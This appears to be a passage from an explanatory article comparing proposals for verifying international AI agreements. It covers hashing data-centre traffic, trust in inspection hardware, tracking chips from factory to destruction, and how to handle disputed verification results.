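| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | Hashes of traffic | Optical parts and the site's isolation | A few months of engineering for a demonstration |
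| Cankaya | Hashes and short answers about samples | Optical parts, cabling, seals and access to the building | Weeks or months to deploy, as a goal |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Compliance results; reports from staff | Chips, sensors and recorders, depending on the layer | Little for methods based on people; substantial research for the rest |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspectors' counts, or location signals | Chips and data centers | None for basic inspections; under two years to design and test one add-on device; years for most methods |
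| Harack and colleagues | Results of private computations | Checking hardware and a shared data center | Existing hardware for some agreements; major investment for others |

The add-on device in the table is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, and engineers could fit it to existing chips after testing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches its fairly hopeful view even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. But the proposals come from a small, overlapping group of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Cankaya and Scher have both worked at MIRI. Scher also helped write the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, an author of the RAND paper.

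### Who checks the checking equipment?

An operator takes a serious risk by letting a rival's computer read its model weights, even if the computer is in the operator's own building. The verifier risks having its equipment altered or replaced while it is there.

Cankaya replies that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both would inspect only simple parts such as the splitters, in which the glass cores of two fibers touch. A microscope can show that the splitters contain no electronics. To get a false all-clear, the operator would have to corrupt the verifier's cluster, and perhaps the third party's, without causing a disagreement. The clusters therefore must not share a weakness, which may be hard to guarantee when a few companies make most advanced chips.

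*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides use the same simple, public designs for recorders and sensors, and dismantle random samples of them. The verifier would supply and run the computers in a trusted cluster outside the data center, while the operator would control the surrounding room and check that nobody carried data out.

These precautions reduce the need to trust chips but increase the need for physical security. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, so the operator would still have to accept a foreign presence. Cankaya also concedes that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter, and leaves open how to install and power the analysis equipment securely. Putting an analysis room in every data center creates more places where data could leak, while sharing one requires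 moving confidential data between buildings.

### Sites without a gateway

The April paper does not cover undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the violation hardest to detect.

That paper suggests tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as a backup. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because a state can hide one and developers can increasingly spread a training run over several sites. Tracking would work best for new chips, because inspectors would have to find the existing ones first.

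Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the verifier regularly confirmed their compliance. An undeclared cluster would soon become useless. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, so that the verifier couldn't abuse this power. The method would need much better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

### Alerts and disputed results

Rapid alerts still need some signal from the site. Cankaya's design keeps the revealing data on site but uploads hashes continuously, so if they stopped arriving, that would be a warning. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the rate at which hashes arrive would still show roughly how busy the cluster's outside links are. Storing the hashes in an on-site recorder would hide this, but the operator could then withhold them.

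The verifier's cluster can leak one bit of information from the analysis room by deliberately disagreeing with the other clusters so that no answer comes out. Cankaya would set a limit on such failures and investigate if they exceeded it. It is still unclear how to send an alarm securely when the two sides' equipment disagrees.

Automatic reruns might produce an answer within a day, but a mismatch wouldn't show whether the operator had cheated or a chip had made an error. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for common false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate them. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving if necessary to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

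The operator could also refuse to supply the data behind a hash. Cankaya would treat that as a failed check.
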